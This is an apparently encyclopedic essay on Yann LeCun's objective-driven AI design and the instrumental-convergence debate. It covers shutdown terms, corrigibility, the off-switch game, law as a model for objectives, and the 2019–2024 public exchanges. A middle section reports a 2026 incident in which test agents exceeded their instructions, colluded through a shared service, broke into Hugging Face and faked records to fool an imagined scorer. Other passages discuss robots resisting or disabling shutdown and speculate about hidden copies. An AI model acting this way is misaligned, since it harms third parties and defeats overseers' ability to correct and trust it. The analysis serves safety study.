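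The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list of useful means in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked which choices an agent with randomly selected desires would favour. He found a bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He found no bias towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the result gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. Christian Tarsney (2025) thinks the claim that agents tend to want power contains some truth but often predicts little, because one can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He argues that the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

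Another common objection is that the theorem describes perfect planners, whereas training produces imperfect systems that may not pursue their reward at all. Turner himself has warned against using the result to predict what trained systems will do. The objection applies less to LeCun's design than to language models, because LeCun's agent searches for the plan with the lowest cost. Its world model and planning horizon limit that search, but its developers will be trying to improve both.

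### Writing a term for shutdown

LeCun responds to the coffee robot example by saying that "simple terms in the objective" would prevent such behaviour. He did not write out a term for obeying shutdown in that exchange, and writing one has proved surprisingly difficult.

The obvious term gives the robot a penalty of 1,000 for continuing to run after somebody has pressed the off switch. The robot would then obey the switch, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from pressing it. It could hide the switch, lock the door, or tell its owner that everything was fine. Designers could penalize those actions too, but they would have to define them. Closing a door to keep the heat in also delays an owner on the way to the switch, and an honest report of good progress also makes the owner less likely to press it.

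Stuart Armstrong proposed a neater solution, adjusting the cost of being switched off so that the robot neither gains nor loses from it. If failing again costs 100, carrying on with a hard job that has a 30 percent chance of failure costs 30 on average, so the cost of being switched off would also be set to 30.

| Cost the designers assign to being switched off | Compared with carrying on | What the robot has a reason to do |
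|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 worse | Prevent the switch-off |
| 30 | The same | Neither cause nor prevent it |
| 0 | 30 better | Get itself switched off |

Only the middle row gives an owner what they want, and the right value for the shutdown term changes with each task and each step within it. In LeCun's architecture, the estimate of how the rest of the task would go comes partly from the trainable critic, so a hardwired shutdown term would have to take its value from a component that keeps learning.

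Armstrong worked on the problem with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Corrigibility* (2015), which calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who correct it. They found that a robot indifferent to being switched off has no reason to keep the switch working, or to make sure that any helper it builds will obey the same switch. If repairing a broken switch would lower its utility by 1, the robot leaves it broken. They did not find a proposal that met all their requirements.

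Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, later proved that agents satisfying a few seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent a shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so. His remedy is an agent that lacks any preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later. An agent that was merely indifferent would choose to stay on if someone added the slightest advantage to staying on, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference. LeCun's cost module could not represent this lack of preference because it gives every plan a single number, so for any two plans, either one scores lower or they tie.

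Russell prefers to make the robot unsure about what people want. In the off-switch game, which he published with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in 2016, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the robot thinks its plan has a 70 percent chance of being worth 60 to the owner and a 30 percent chance of doing 100 of damage, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 if the owner judges correctly, because the owner stops the plan whenever it is harmful. The robot therefore has a reason of its own to leave the switch alone.

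The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the owner less reliable. In this example, waiting remains the better choice until the owner's error rate reaches about 42 percent. If the robot were 99 percent sure that its plan was good, it would do better to act alone once that rate passed 2 percent. LeCun's agent has a fixed cost function and no doubt that it is the right one, so it gains nothing by waiting. To give it a reason to wait, designers would have to build in some uncertainty about the cost function, which fits poorly with an objective that is supposed to be immutable and complete.

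Makers of a household robot can avoid much of this difficulty. They can put the off switch out of the arm's reach, let the owner cut the power by radio, bar the planner from interfering with either, and give the robot only short tasks. That would probably be enough for a machine that cannot copy itself and is not especially persuasive. Software agents are harder to contain, and some escaped containment in July 2026.

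### The Hugging Face incident

Early that month OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test of hacking skill that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The instructions ruled out any other route. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible, but the agents were not told this.

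Two outside investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were exchanging messages through a shared software service. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the proof for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI apparently ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the computed proof.

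They set out to fool the imagined scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours soon joined in. An AI system then labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. By its labels, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 66 had a broader interest in shared computers or login credentials, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers may be somewhat off.

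This looks much like instrumental convergence. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests a drive to dominate anyone. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they gathered credentials, internet access and allies because those seemed useful for passing it. They often went ahead with the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, in case they found something useful, much as one would expect from Omohundro's argument about resources.

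The agents also knew that the attack went beyond their instructions. One reasoned that the task was impossible and others were doing it, so "We should continue." A few held back, including one that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it, and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it counted as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

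The evidence fits the theory less well on self-preservation, the part made famous by the coffee robot. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. Other agents pressed them to do it, sometimes hard. One hesitated to give up its remaining time, then decided the sacrifice was rational given how many others would gain. Several volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, so training may also explain some of this behaviour.

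A shared goal makes a soft guardrail much weaker. An agent facing an impossible task will fail, at a cost of 100, if it stays honest. If an attack costs 1 in effort and has a 20 percent chance of revealing a way to cheat, its average cost is 81, so a guardrail would have to add a cost of more than 19 to deter it. If the agent also counts the failures of 299 others in the same position, the attack has a 20 percent chance of avoiding a total cost of 30,000, and the guardrail would have to add more than 5,999.

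LeCun told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun again blamed the sandboxes and called the incidents totally preventable. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, likewise told PBS that machines going rogue was the wrong story. Both are right that better isolation would probably have prevented the attack.

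LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is harder to accept. OpenAI had asked them to use one specified weakness in one piece of software, and they broke into another company. He may mean that they pursued the score they had been told to pursue. That is fair, but it is also Russell's argument. Although poor sandboxes let the agents get out, they tried to get out and did serious harm because it served an ordinary goal, and nobody had to build in a desire for power.

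Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that after another jump of this size, agents could try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She presents this as her personal view, and she extrapolates from very few cases. The agents put great effort into faking their records, but they were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely thought about hiding from people. When Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July, the agents the investigators quote mostly waited or told the others. The investigation covered events only up to that day, and OpenAI says agents later compromised more of its own systems.

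The incident is only indirect evidence about LeCun's design, because these were language-model agents without a cost module. The rule against other routes was a sentence in their instructions, and they treated it largely as something the scorer might check. A planner with a hard constraint against using unapproved computers would have rejected any plan that it predicted would involve breaking into Hugging Face. But the agents' first unapproved step was to leave messages for one another in a service that OpenAI had given them for installing software. A list of approved computers would have included that service, so the constraint would have allowed the messages.

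## Laws and institutions as a model for designed objectives

Legislators also write rules that miss cases, and most societies still function. LeCun used this as an argument for designed objectives in the 2019 exchange about the coffee robot, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He wrote that people have been correcting misaligned agents for thousands of years. Parents teach their children how to behave, and laws add outside terms to adults' objectives, so someone who might otherwise steal refrains to avoid punishment. Societies even do this for corporations and governments, which LeCun counts as superhuman.

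At its strongest, the argument is that laws work tolerably well even though lawmakers can't remove a citizen's greed or a company's interest in profit. Lawmakers can only attach consequences to actions, and they have to guess which cases will come up, yet most people never rob anyone. Engineers can write a term directly into an agent's cost and replace it if it turns out to be wrong, so their controls ought to work on agents designed to accept them. For this reason, LeCun expects AI to be much easier to control than people.

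### Fines, injunctions and courts

A fine works like a penalty term, which an agent will accept if it gains more by breaking the rule. A courier company, for example, may decide that parking tickets cost less than looking for legal spaces. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is closer to a hard constraint, because a judge can jail people who defy it.

| Legal device | Counterpart in LeCun's design | Main difference |
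|---|---|---|
| Fine | Penalty term | The planner counts every violation it predicts, while an offender pays only if caught |
| Injunction | Hard constraint | A judge can lift an injunction when circumstances change |
| Legislature | The makers, who can replace the cost module | Voters choose legislators but not manufacturers |
| Court | None | Nobody outside the agent rules on whether a plan broke the rule |

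The first row favours LeCun. Suppose a company would save $50 million by breaking a rule that carries a $200 million fine, and has a 20 percent chance of getting caught. Its expected fine is $40 million, so breaking the rule is profitable. A planner with the same figures in its cost function would count the full $200 million, because it scores its own plan and cannot hide the violation from the score.

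LeCun's guardrails are more like speed bumps than speed limits. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, take this distinction from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who separates laws, which threaten punishment afterwards, from architecture, which makes an act difficult. A guardrail that works before an act may well prevent more harm than a law does. But this weakens the analogy with law, because much of what makes law work happens after somebody has acted.

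### Cases the drafters didn't foresee

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's objective to a contract. Economists have long recognised that contracts leave things out, because the parties can't think of every case, drafting more terms costs money, and a court can't verify some of what the parties care about. Designers of objectives face much the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard gaps in objectives as routine and largely unavoidable, not as a sign of bad engineering.

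Their example is a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If there is a vase in her path, she walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A robot with the same contract as its objective has no reason to avoid the vase.

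Adding a term for the vase to the objective would not solve the problem. If the boxes held medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody would mind a broken vase. If the vase were sacred, and the patients believed that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery, the right choice would change again. The worker can usually tell what the people around her would condemn, and she can ask a lawyer when she can't.

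Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need help from norms outside the objective. They want a robot to learn to predict which actions people would judge wrongful, and to count those predicted judgments as a cost, rather than have a particular community's values built in, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. Even very young children do something similar when they protest that somebody has broken the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned.

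In LeCun's architecture, the ability to interpret unforeseen cases would have to come from a learned component, not from the fixed terms. He allowed for such a component in 2019, when he wrote that people should be able to train part of the objective by interacting with the system, much as they teach children.

### Changing the rules

Legislatures can repeal a bad law. In 2019, LeCun argued that designers must likewise be able to update objectives quickly, because nobody can predict all the effects of a set of incentives. His later ban on outside changes to the intrinsic cost conflicts with that argument.

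An agent may have a reason to resist an update to its objective. Under a contract, a party who benefits from the old terms can demand payment to give them up, as a tenant with three years left on a lease can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a capable robot that expects people to rewrite its objective could withhold information to keep its current one. They suggest that designers choose the first objective with later changes in mind.

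They also draw a lesson from the economics of measurement. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them for test scores, because test preparation would crowd out harder-to-measure goals such as creative problem-solving. For a self-driving car, this might mean deliberately weakening the reward for speed so that a weak and noisy signal about courtesy to other drivers can still influence its behavior. A designer who adds guardrails without weakening the task cost misses this option.

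### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how an organisation can meet a measured standard while defeating its purpose. American regulators limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit to 0.07 grams per mile and checked compliance on a test stand. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of 18 September 2015, Volkswagen had installed software that recognised a test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and running time. The car ran its full emission controls during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. The notice covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, and the company soon admitted that some 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

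The cheating lasted for years because regulators tested the cars on a stand rather than on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments, and published their results in 2014. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, disobeying supervisors, told California regulators that the cars behaved differently on the test stand. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, on top of much larger civil settlements. The European Union began requiring emissions tests on the road.

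LeCun's agent could not cheat in quite this way, because it scores plans with its own predictions, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew what the regulators didn't. But if those predictions were wrong, nothing inside the architecture would reveal the error the way the portable instruments revealed Volkswagen's cheating. Designers would have to add a separate instrument, and somebody would have to compare its record with the agent's.

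A planner also has no counterpart to a company's employees, any of whom may refuse an order or report it. Many at Volkswagen evidently did neither, but one employee helped end the scheme. A planner's modules have no conscience that might lead them to object to the cost function.

### Corporations as a warning

Russell used the corporate comparison against LeCun in the 2019 exchange, describing a corporation as a machine that maximises a fixed objective, profit. He argued that nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they planned for global warming decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else. LeCun, who worked at Facebook at the time, had said that only very stupid people would put a bad objective into a super-powerful system. Russell replied that Facebook had done so by maximising clicks on a platform that reaches billions of people.

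LeCun saw nothing unusual in the Facebook story. The company noticed bad side effects and stopped maximising clicks, and he thought societies correct any set of incentives the same way. He conceded that the control of corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI.

Russell's best reply is that some harms are hard to measure. Governments can tax pollution because they can measure it, provided the polluter isn't too powerful. It is much harder to measure the harm done when a system manipulates what people want and believe.

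Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, raised a related worry about power. Badly written laws did limited, local damage when everyone subject to them was weak. A more capable agent finds loopholes more easily and does more harm with each one, leaving less time to react. Bengio suggested fining companies that damage the common good even when they haven't broken an explicit law. That would narrow the loopholes, but companies would have less warning of what might get them fined.

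LeCun thought that equally powerful AI systems could supply the missing force by acting as police with jurisdiction only over other AIs. They could also help set objectives, rather like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell a generator's images from real ones. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator ends up producing a single kind of output. An immutable cost is like a fixed discriminator, whereas courts keep learning because judges see new tricks and rule on them.

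Societies keep most companies roughly within the law, partly through design. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American states grant charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. Directors must monitor for violations, and those who deliberately cause one breach their duty to the company. This decently supports LeCun's view that people can build lawfulness into an artificial agent. But these measures all rely on humans who can understand a new situation, fear punishment and work at roughly the same speed as their regulators.

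### Obeying the law itself

O'Keefe and colleagues go beyond analogy and propose that AI agents follow actual human law. Their law-following AI is loyal to the person it works for but refuses illegal orders and illegal methods. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its principal into trouble. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who likewise cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart pointed out that many people instead take an "internal point of view" and treat a rule as a reason to act. A planner with a soft penalty resembles the bad man because it weighs the penalty against the benefit of violating the guardrail, though it can't count on going undetected. A planner with a hard constraint behaves more like the people Hart described, whether or not it treats the rule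 as a reason.

The proposal matters most where punishment is weak. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. American law lets the prisoner sue a human warden. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the software isn't a legal person, the staff were deceived and the state may be immune.

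A law-following agent has a fixed commitment to obey rules that can change. Its designers would build in something like "obey the law in force" rather than an immutable list of rules such as "stay a metre from people". The agent would look up the relevant statutes and court decisions, track amendments and consult a lawyer in hard cases. If a city banned delivery robots from a street, the agent could comply the same day, while a robot with a fixed list would need new software. O'Keefe and colleagues put core criminal, constitutional and tort law first, without asking for perfect obedience to every law, and think the case for law-following is strongest for agents that exercise government power.

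Law also covers some harms that nobody listed. Most legal systems require people to take reasonable care, so a robot that hands a toddler a knife could break that rule even if no statute mentions knives. Participants in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discuss how well language models judge reasonableness. One experiment found that models, like human jurors, give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost, although most legal scholars favour the opposite. In other experiments, models and people differed in some cases.

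The same participants worried about obedience that is too strict. People often chafe at perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support, and privacy rules that regulators seldom enforce could be restrictive in ways their drafters never intended if always obeyed. Designers would also have to choose between the words of a law and its purpose. Hart's example, a ban on vehicles in a park, would keep out an ambulance if read literally.

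Work in 2026 has widened the idea. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, proposes a "law-first" approach and contrasts it with the older picture of law as an umpire that calls fouls on AI from above. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that designers could borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation as well as the content of laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns against assuming that the legal order will adapt by itself. It notes that society was predicted to reject autonomous agents without a credible means of making them safe, but hasn't done so. That undercuts LeCun's confidence that nobody would be foolish enough to leave the safeguards out.

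O'Keefe and colleagues stress that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an agent will follow any set of constraints, legal or otherwise. In LeCun's design, the guardrail would be a learned network that predicts whether a court would find a plan illegal, and it would share the weaknesses of other learned guardrails. It might also give good scores to plans that influence the courts. But when a judge rules against a plan that the network had passed, its makers can retrain it on the ruling. This would give the cost module some independent correction, which a hardwired kindness score lacks.

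## The public debate over objective design, 2019 to 2024

LeCun compared objectives to laws in a Facebook argument in September 2019, and he spent the next five years defending the view behind the comparison. He held that making AI safe mostly means designing a good objective, and that engineers can do this by building, testing and correcting, as they do with other hard problems.

### The Facebook thread

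The argument began when LeCun posted a link to the article he had written with Zador. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, copied the comments to the forum under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Elliot Olds, a commenter, opened by arguing that an AI built to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because that would interfere with its goal. Russell added his example of the coffee robot. LeCun replied that the problem could arise only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were also "ridiculously stupid" about its objective. He argued that competent builders would include safeguards and keep a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine did something unforeseen. If that failed, he said, people could build a second machine to stop the first or attack it physically,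 since a virus can kill a person without being intelligent.

He compared leaving out the safeguards to building a car without brakes. In an earlier statement, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes on his website, the car also had a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off.

Zador objected that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan. People might retaliate or build protector robots, and a robot powerful enough to ignore these threats could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he had claimed only that pressing the button was the best plan in the situation he had defined. Both could be right, because Russell was proving that a robot can do harm without a drive to dominate, while Zador was estimating how often it would choose that particular harm. Zador's force field example also supported Russell's case, because a robot that nobody can switch off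 was one of the outcomes Russell wanted to avoid.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values. Russell said people do it all the time, because the standard way of building AI is to give a system a fixed objective and let it optimise. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that an objective needs too many caveats for anyone to write them all down, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

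By the end, each of the main speakers had given some ground.

| Speaker | Conceded | Still maintained |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Designing good objectives is hard, and nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed one | Existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such" |
| Zador | Value alignment matters, and nobody has solved it | Talk of killer robots distracts from more serious problems |
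| Bengio | People control machines better than they control one another, because they can design a machine's objective | A future system might foil attempts to give it a safe one |
| Russell | Facebook did manage to replace a bad objective | The new objective was presumably fixed too, inside a company nobody could switch off |

LeCun thought he and Russell agreed that people must be able to update objectives. In his view, they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system with a bad objective that was "(somehow) un-modifiable". Olds's stock-market AI was already an example of how that could happen, since a system that resists being shut down has much the same reason to resist being changed. LeCun answered that engineers can physically modify a machine's firmware. They can if the machine can't interfere, but he didn't explain how they would keep their access to a planner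 that predicted the change would disrupt its plans.

He also argued that the systems of the time were no cause for worry because developers trained them in advance. The systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective, he wrote, so they could not depart from what they had learned. This was a fair description of most AI in 2019, but it doesn't apply to the agent he proposed three years later, which pursues its objective while it runs. The reassurance he offered Russell therefore doesn't cover his own design.

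Bengio, who tried to summarise the argument, suggested that the dispute was partly about how much risk to accept. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving value alignment and Russell was not. If failure would kill everyone, the remaining 0.1 percent would amount to nearly 8 million expected deaths, so people could agree on the odds and still disagree about how urgent the work was. Bengio meant the 99.9 percent figure as an illustration, and neither side gave its own estimate.

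### LeCun and Yudkowsky

By the spring of 2023 ChatGPT had made the subject front-page news, and an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In a conversation about the pause with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, LeCun repeated his argument from 2019 that people were very unlikely to be smart enough to build superintelligent systems but not smart enough to design good objectives for them.

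In April LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. He said that an agent that optimises its objectives while it runs will behave according to them, so the only remaining problem is matching the objectives to human values. He thought this was manageable because societies already do it for corporations through corporate law.

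Yudkowsky argues that developers can't reliably train a system to have a goal they choose, because training may produce a system with a different goal. LeCun's separate cost module avoids part of this problem, but the difficulty returns in learned parts such as the critic.

On corporations, Yudkowsky replied that humans "scale very poorly". He doubted that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. A company can do far more work than one person, but its best idea is still one that some person in it could have had, so regulators have never had to control anything that thinks much better than they do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. LeCun's side could answer that most of what makes companies hard to control, such as lobbying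 and litigation, does grow with the number of people working on it. Even so, the comparison with corporate law is of little use for judging an agent that can find strategies no regulator would think of.

LeCun also wrote that, at worst, people wouldn't find a way to make such systems safe and so wouldn't deploy them. This assumes that developers will recognise an unsafe system before using it, and that all of them will then decide not to deploy it. Yudkowsky disputes both assumptions, but much of the exchange was personal. LeCun accused him of frightening young people into depression, and Yudkowsky answered that LeCun worked for Facebook.

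That same month LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI had a significant probability of killing everyone. At the end of May, Bengio and Hinton both signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The Munk Debate

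At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on LessWrong, gives the opening vote as 67 percent for the motion and 33 percent against, with 92 percent of the audience saying they might change their minds. The organisers' final count was 64 percent for and 36 percent against. LeCun and Mitchell won because the rules favour the side that gains votes, although most of the audience still supported the motion.

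LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. Byrnes pointed out in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, though not through language models, and saw no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Mitchell thought that language models and LeCun's programme would both fall short, and that dangerous AI was not coming in the foreseeable future. LeCun's timeline was therefore closer to his opponents' than to Mitchell's.

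Byrnes compared LeCun's position to an outsider's view of city fires. Fires seldom spread through a modern city, so an outsider may reasonably conclude that they aren't much of a threat. But they seldom spread because of the work of a fire chief who thinks about them constantly. LeCun was predicting that somebody would do the fire chief's job, while Bengio and Tegmark were asking people to start doing it, so a listener could agree with both and still not know how to vote.

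Byrnes also complained that all four speakers kept drifting into other subjects, such as how soon dangerous AI would arrive and what governments should do. On timing, he wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He also treated policy as a separate question from risk. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10 percent, but he was weakly against the proposed ban on large training runs.

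In an earlier debate with Russell, Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. If she were right, designers wouldn't need to write a perfect objective. Byrnes replies that common sense involves both knowledge and motivation, and that a machine may have the knowledge without the motivation. For example, it may know that people think it wrong to murder a friend for his belongings without being motivated by that knowledge. An agent built to LeCun's design could have the same problem, since its cost may leave out something its world model predicts.

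### From MIT to Sacramento

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a project to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. LeCun replied that nobody simply "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or human societies, because engineers make things reliable through continuous refinement. In a talk at MIT two weeks later, he proposed trial and error in sandboxed systems, and wrote on the same slide that people already know how to design objectives for superhuman entities, and that "it's called law making".

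LeCun objected even more strongly to the motive he saw behind the talk of extinction. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that suited them. He thought it would be a catastrophe if a few companies controlled AI, and in March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this concentration of power was a much bigger danger than everything else.

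OpenAI's alignment project collapsed in May 2024, when its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the world urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that someone first needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He had become blunter by October, when TechCrunch published *Meta’s Yann LeCun says worries about AI’s existential threat are ‘complete B.S.’* (2024).

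Between those two statements, California nearly enacted a law on the question. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties, and be able to shut a model down completely while it was under their control. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. LeCun opposed it, arguing that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than research and development, and that developers would stop releasing their technology if they were liable for other people's misuse. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

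LeCun's opposition to the shutdown requirement is hard to reconcile with his position in 2019, when he called it incompetent not to build in a way of correcting a machine's objective. The bill would have made a cruder form of correction compulsory for a handful of rich developers. His better argument was about open models. A developer can't recall files that thousands of people have copied, so fear of liability might have kept such models from being released. But for the same reason, nobody can guarantee corrections to an open model's objective, and both sides could have discussed that conflict with much less talk of delusion and doom.

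### Whether failures will come gradually

LeCun called it utterly impossible for AI to leap far beyond human ability almost overnight, a scenario known as a "hard takeoff". Schneier on Security (2023) cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's similar view that the dangers will not be sudden and people will have time to change course. Yudkowsky thinks a sudden leap is likely enough that nobody should plan on a second attempt.

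However, behaviour could change abruptly even if capability rose smoothly. In the earlier shutdown example, a robot expects a loss of 10 if it leaves its off switch alone. If disabling the switch would mean a loss of 20 in time and effort, it leaves the switch alone. Suppose each new version finds disabling the switch a little easier, so that this second loss falls to 15, then 11, then 9. The first three versions leave the switch alone and the fourth disables it, although the objective never changed and no version was much more capable than the last. Testers could catch this by measuring how close the two losses were in each version, but not by watching the robot's behaviour.

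The Hugging Face attack in 2026 gave LeCun's side some support, because it was a serious failure that people survived and responded to. But he blamed it on leaky sandboxes, which fits poorly with his plan to solve alignment through sandboxed testing.

### Whether everyone will install the guardrails

LeCun mostly discussed systems that nobody had designed yet, and assumed that competent people would design them. Russell and Bengio discussed what hurried or greedy people would do with the designs. In 2019, Bengio worried that no one could guarantee that everyone would act sensibly, and that a person could do great damage with AI well short of superintelligence.

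LeCun's brake analogy illustrates both views. Nobody sells a car without brakes today, partly because regulators forbid it and buyers would notice. A missing guardrail is harder to notice, since a household robot without one may fetch cups perfectly for months. An owner's carelessness can also undo a maker's precautions. TechRadar's *Meta's AI chief is right to call AI fearmongering 'BS'* recalls the Soviet warning system that mistakenly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer who refused to believe it. An AI authorized to launch on such a report could start a war while doing exactly what its objective required, and the mistake would be giving it that authority.

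### Whether good AI can police bad AI

LeCun argues that better-behaved AI will stop AI built by malicious or careless people. In his MIT slides, he wrote that an evil AI would be "inferior to the Good Guys' AI police". In 2019 he argued that a machine designed only to neutralise another will always win if the two have similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The specialised opponent that beat KataGo partly supports LeCun, but it was the attacker, and the police would have to be ready for whichever attack came. A specialist at defending banks would be little use against an engineered disease. LeCun's remark about the virus also weakens his case, since it implies that something can kill a victim much more capable than itself.

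Police AI should work well where a missed attack does limited damage and the defenders can learn from it. If a filter stops 99 percent of a million fraudulent emails, 10,000 get through and some people lose money. If police AI stops 99 percent of attempts to release a pandemic, one that gets through may be enough to cause a catastrophe. LeCun's condition about similar resources also matters, because the owners of a bad system might have more computing power or act first.

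Byrnes raised the more basic objection that powerful good AIs can't protect anyone if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI good. The police AIs would need objectives too, and their designers would face the same problem that produced the criminal AI. LeCun could reply that a narrow objective, such as shutting down one rogue program, is easier to write than a general one. That is probably right, so his argument is most convincing for limited security systems, but a force with authority over every AI in the world would not have a narrow objective.

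### Which problem comes first

LeCun wrote in 2019 that until there was some visible path to an autonomous machine with real intelligence, people were "arguing about the sex of angels". He repeated the phrase to Yudkowsky in 2023, saying that a discussion needed a semi-credible design, and he made the same point in his remark about the house cat. Nobody can test a guardrail on a machine that doesn't exist, and work done too early may suit the wrong kind of machine. Much early writing on alignment was based on agents quite unlike today's language models.

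Russell replied that getting better at pursuing a wrong objective makes a system's behavior worse, and that this is clear without knowing how future systems will improve. His argument supports starting early on the general problem of wrong objectives, but it gives engineers little to build.

By 2023 LeCun could no longer tell critics to wait for a proposal, because he had published a design the year before and Byrnes was criticizing that design. LeCun's paper covers training the world model in far more detail than writing the cost, so engineers who follow it will have the capability before they have the guardrail costs. This is a problem even though LeCun might fairly reply that a position paper isn't a working machine.

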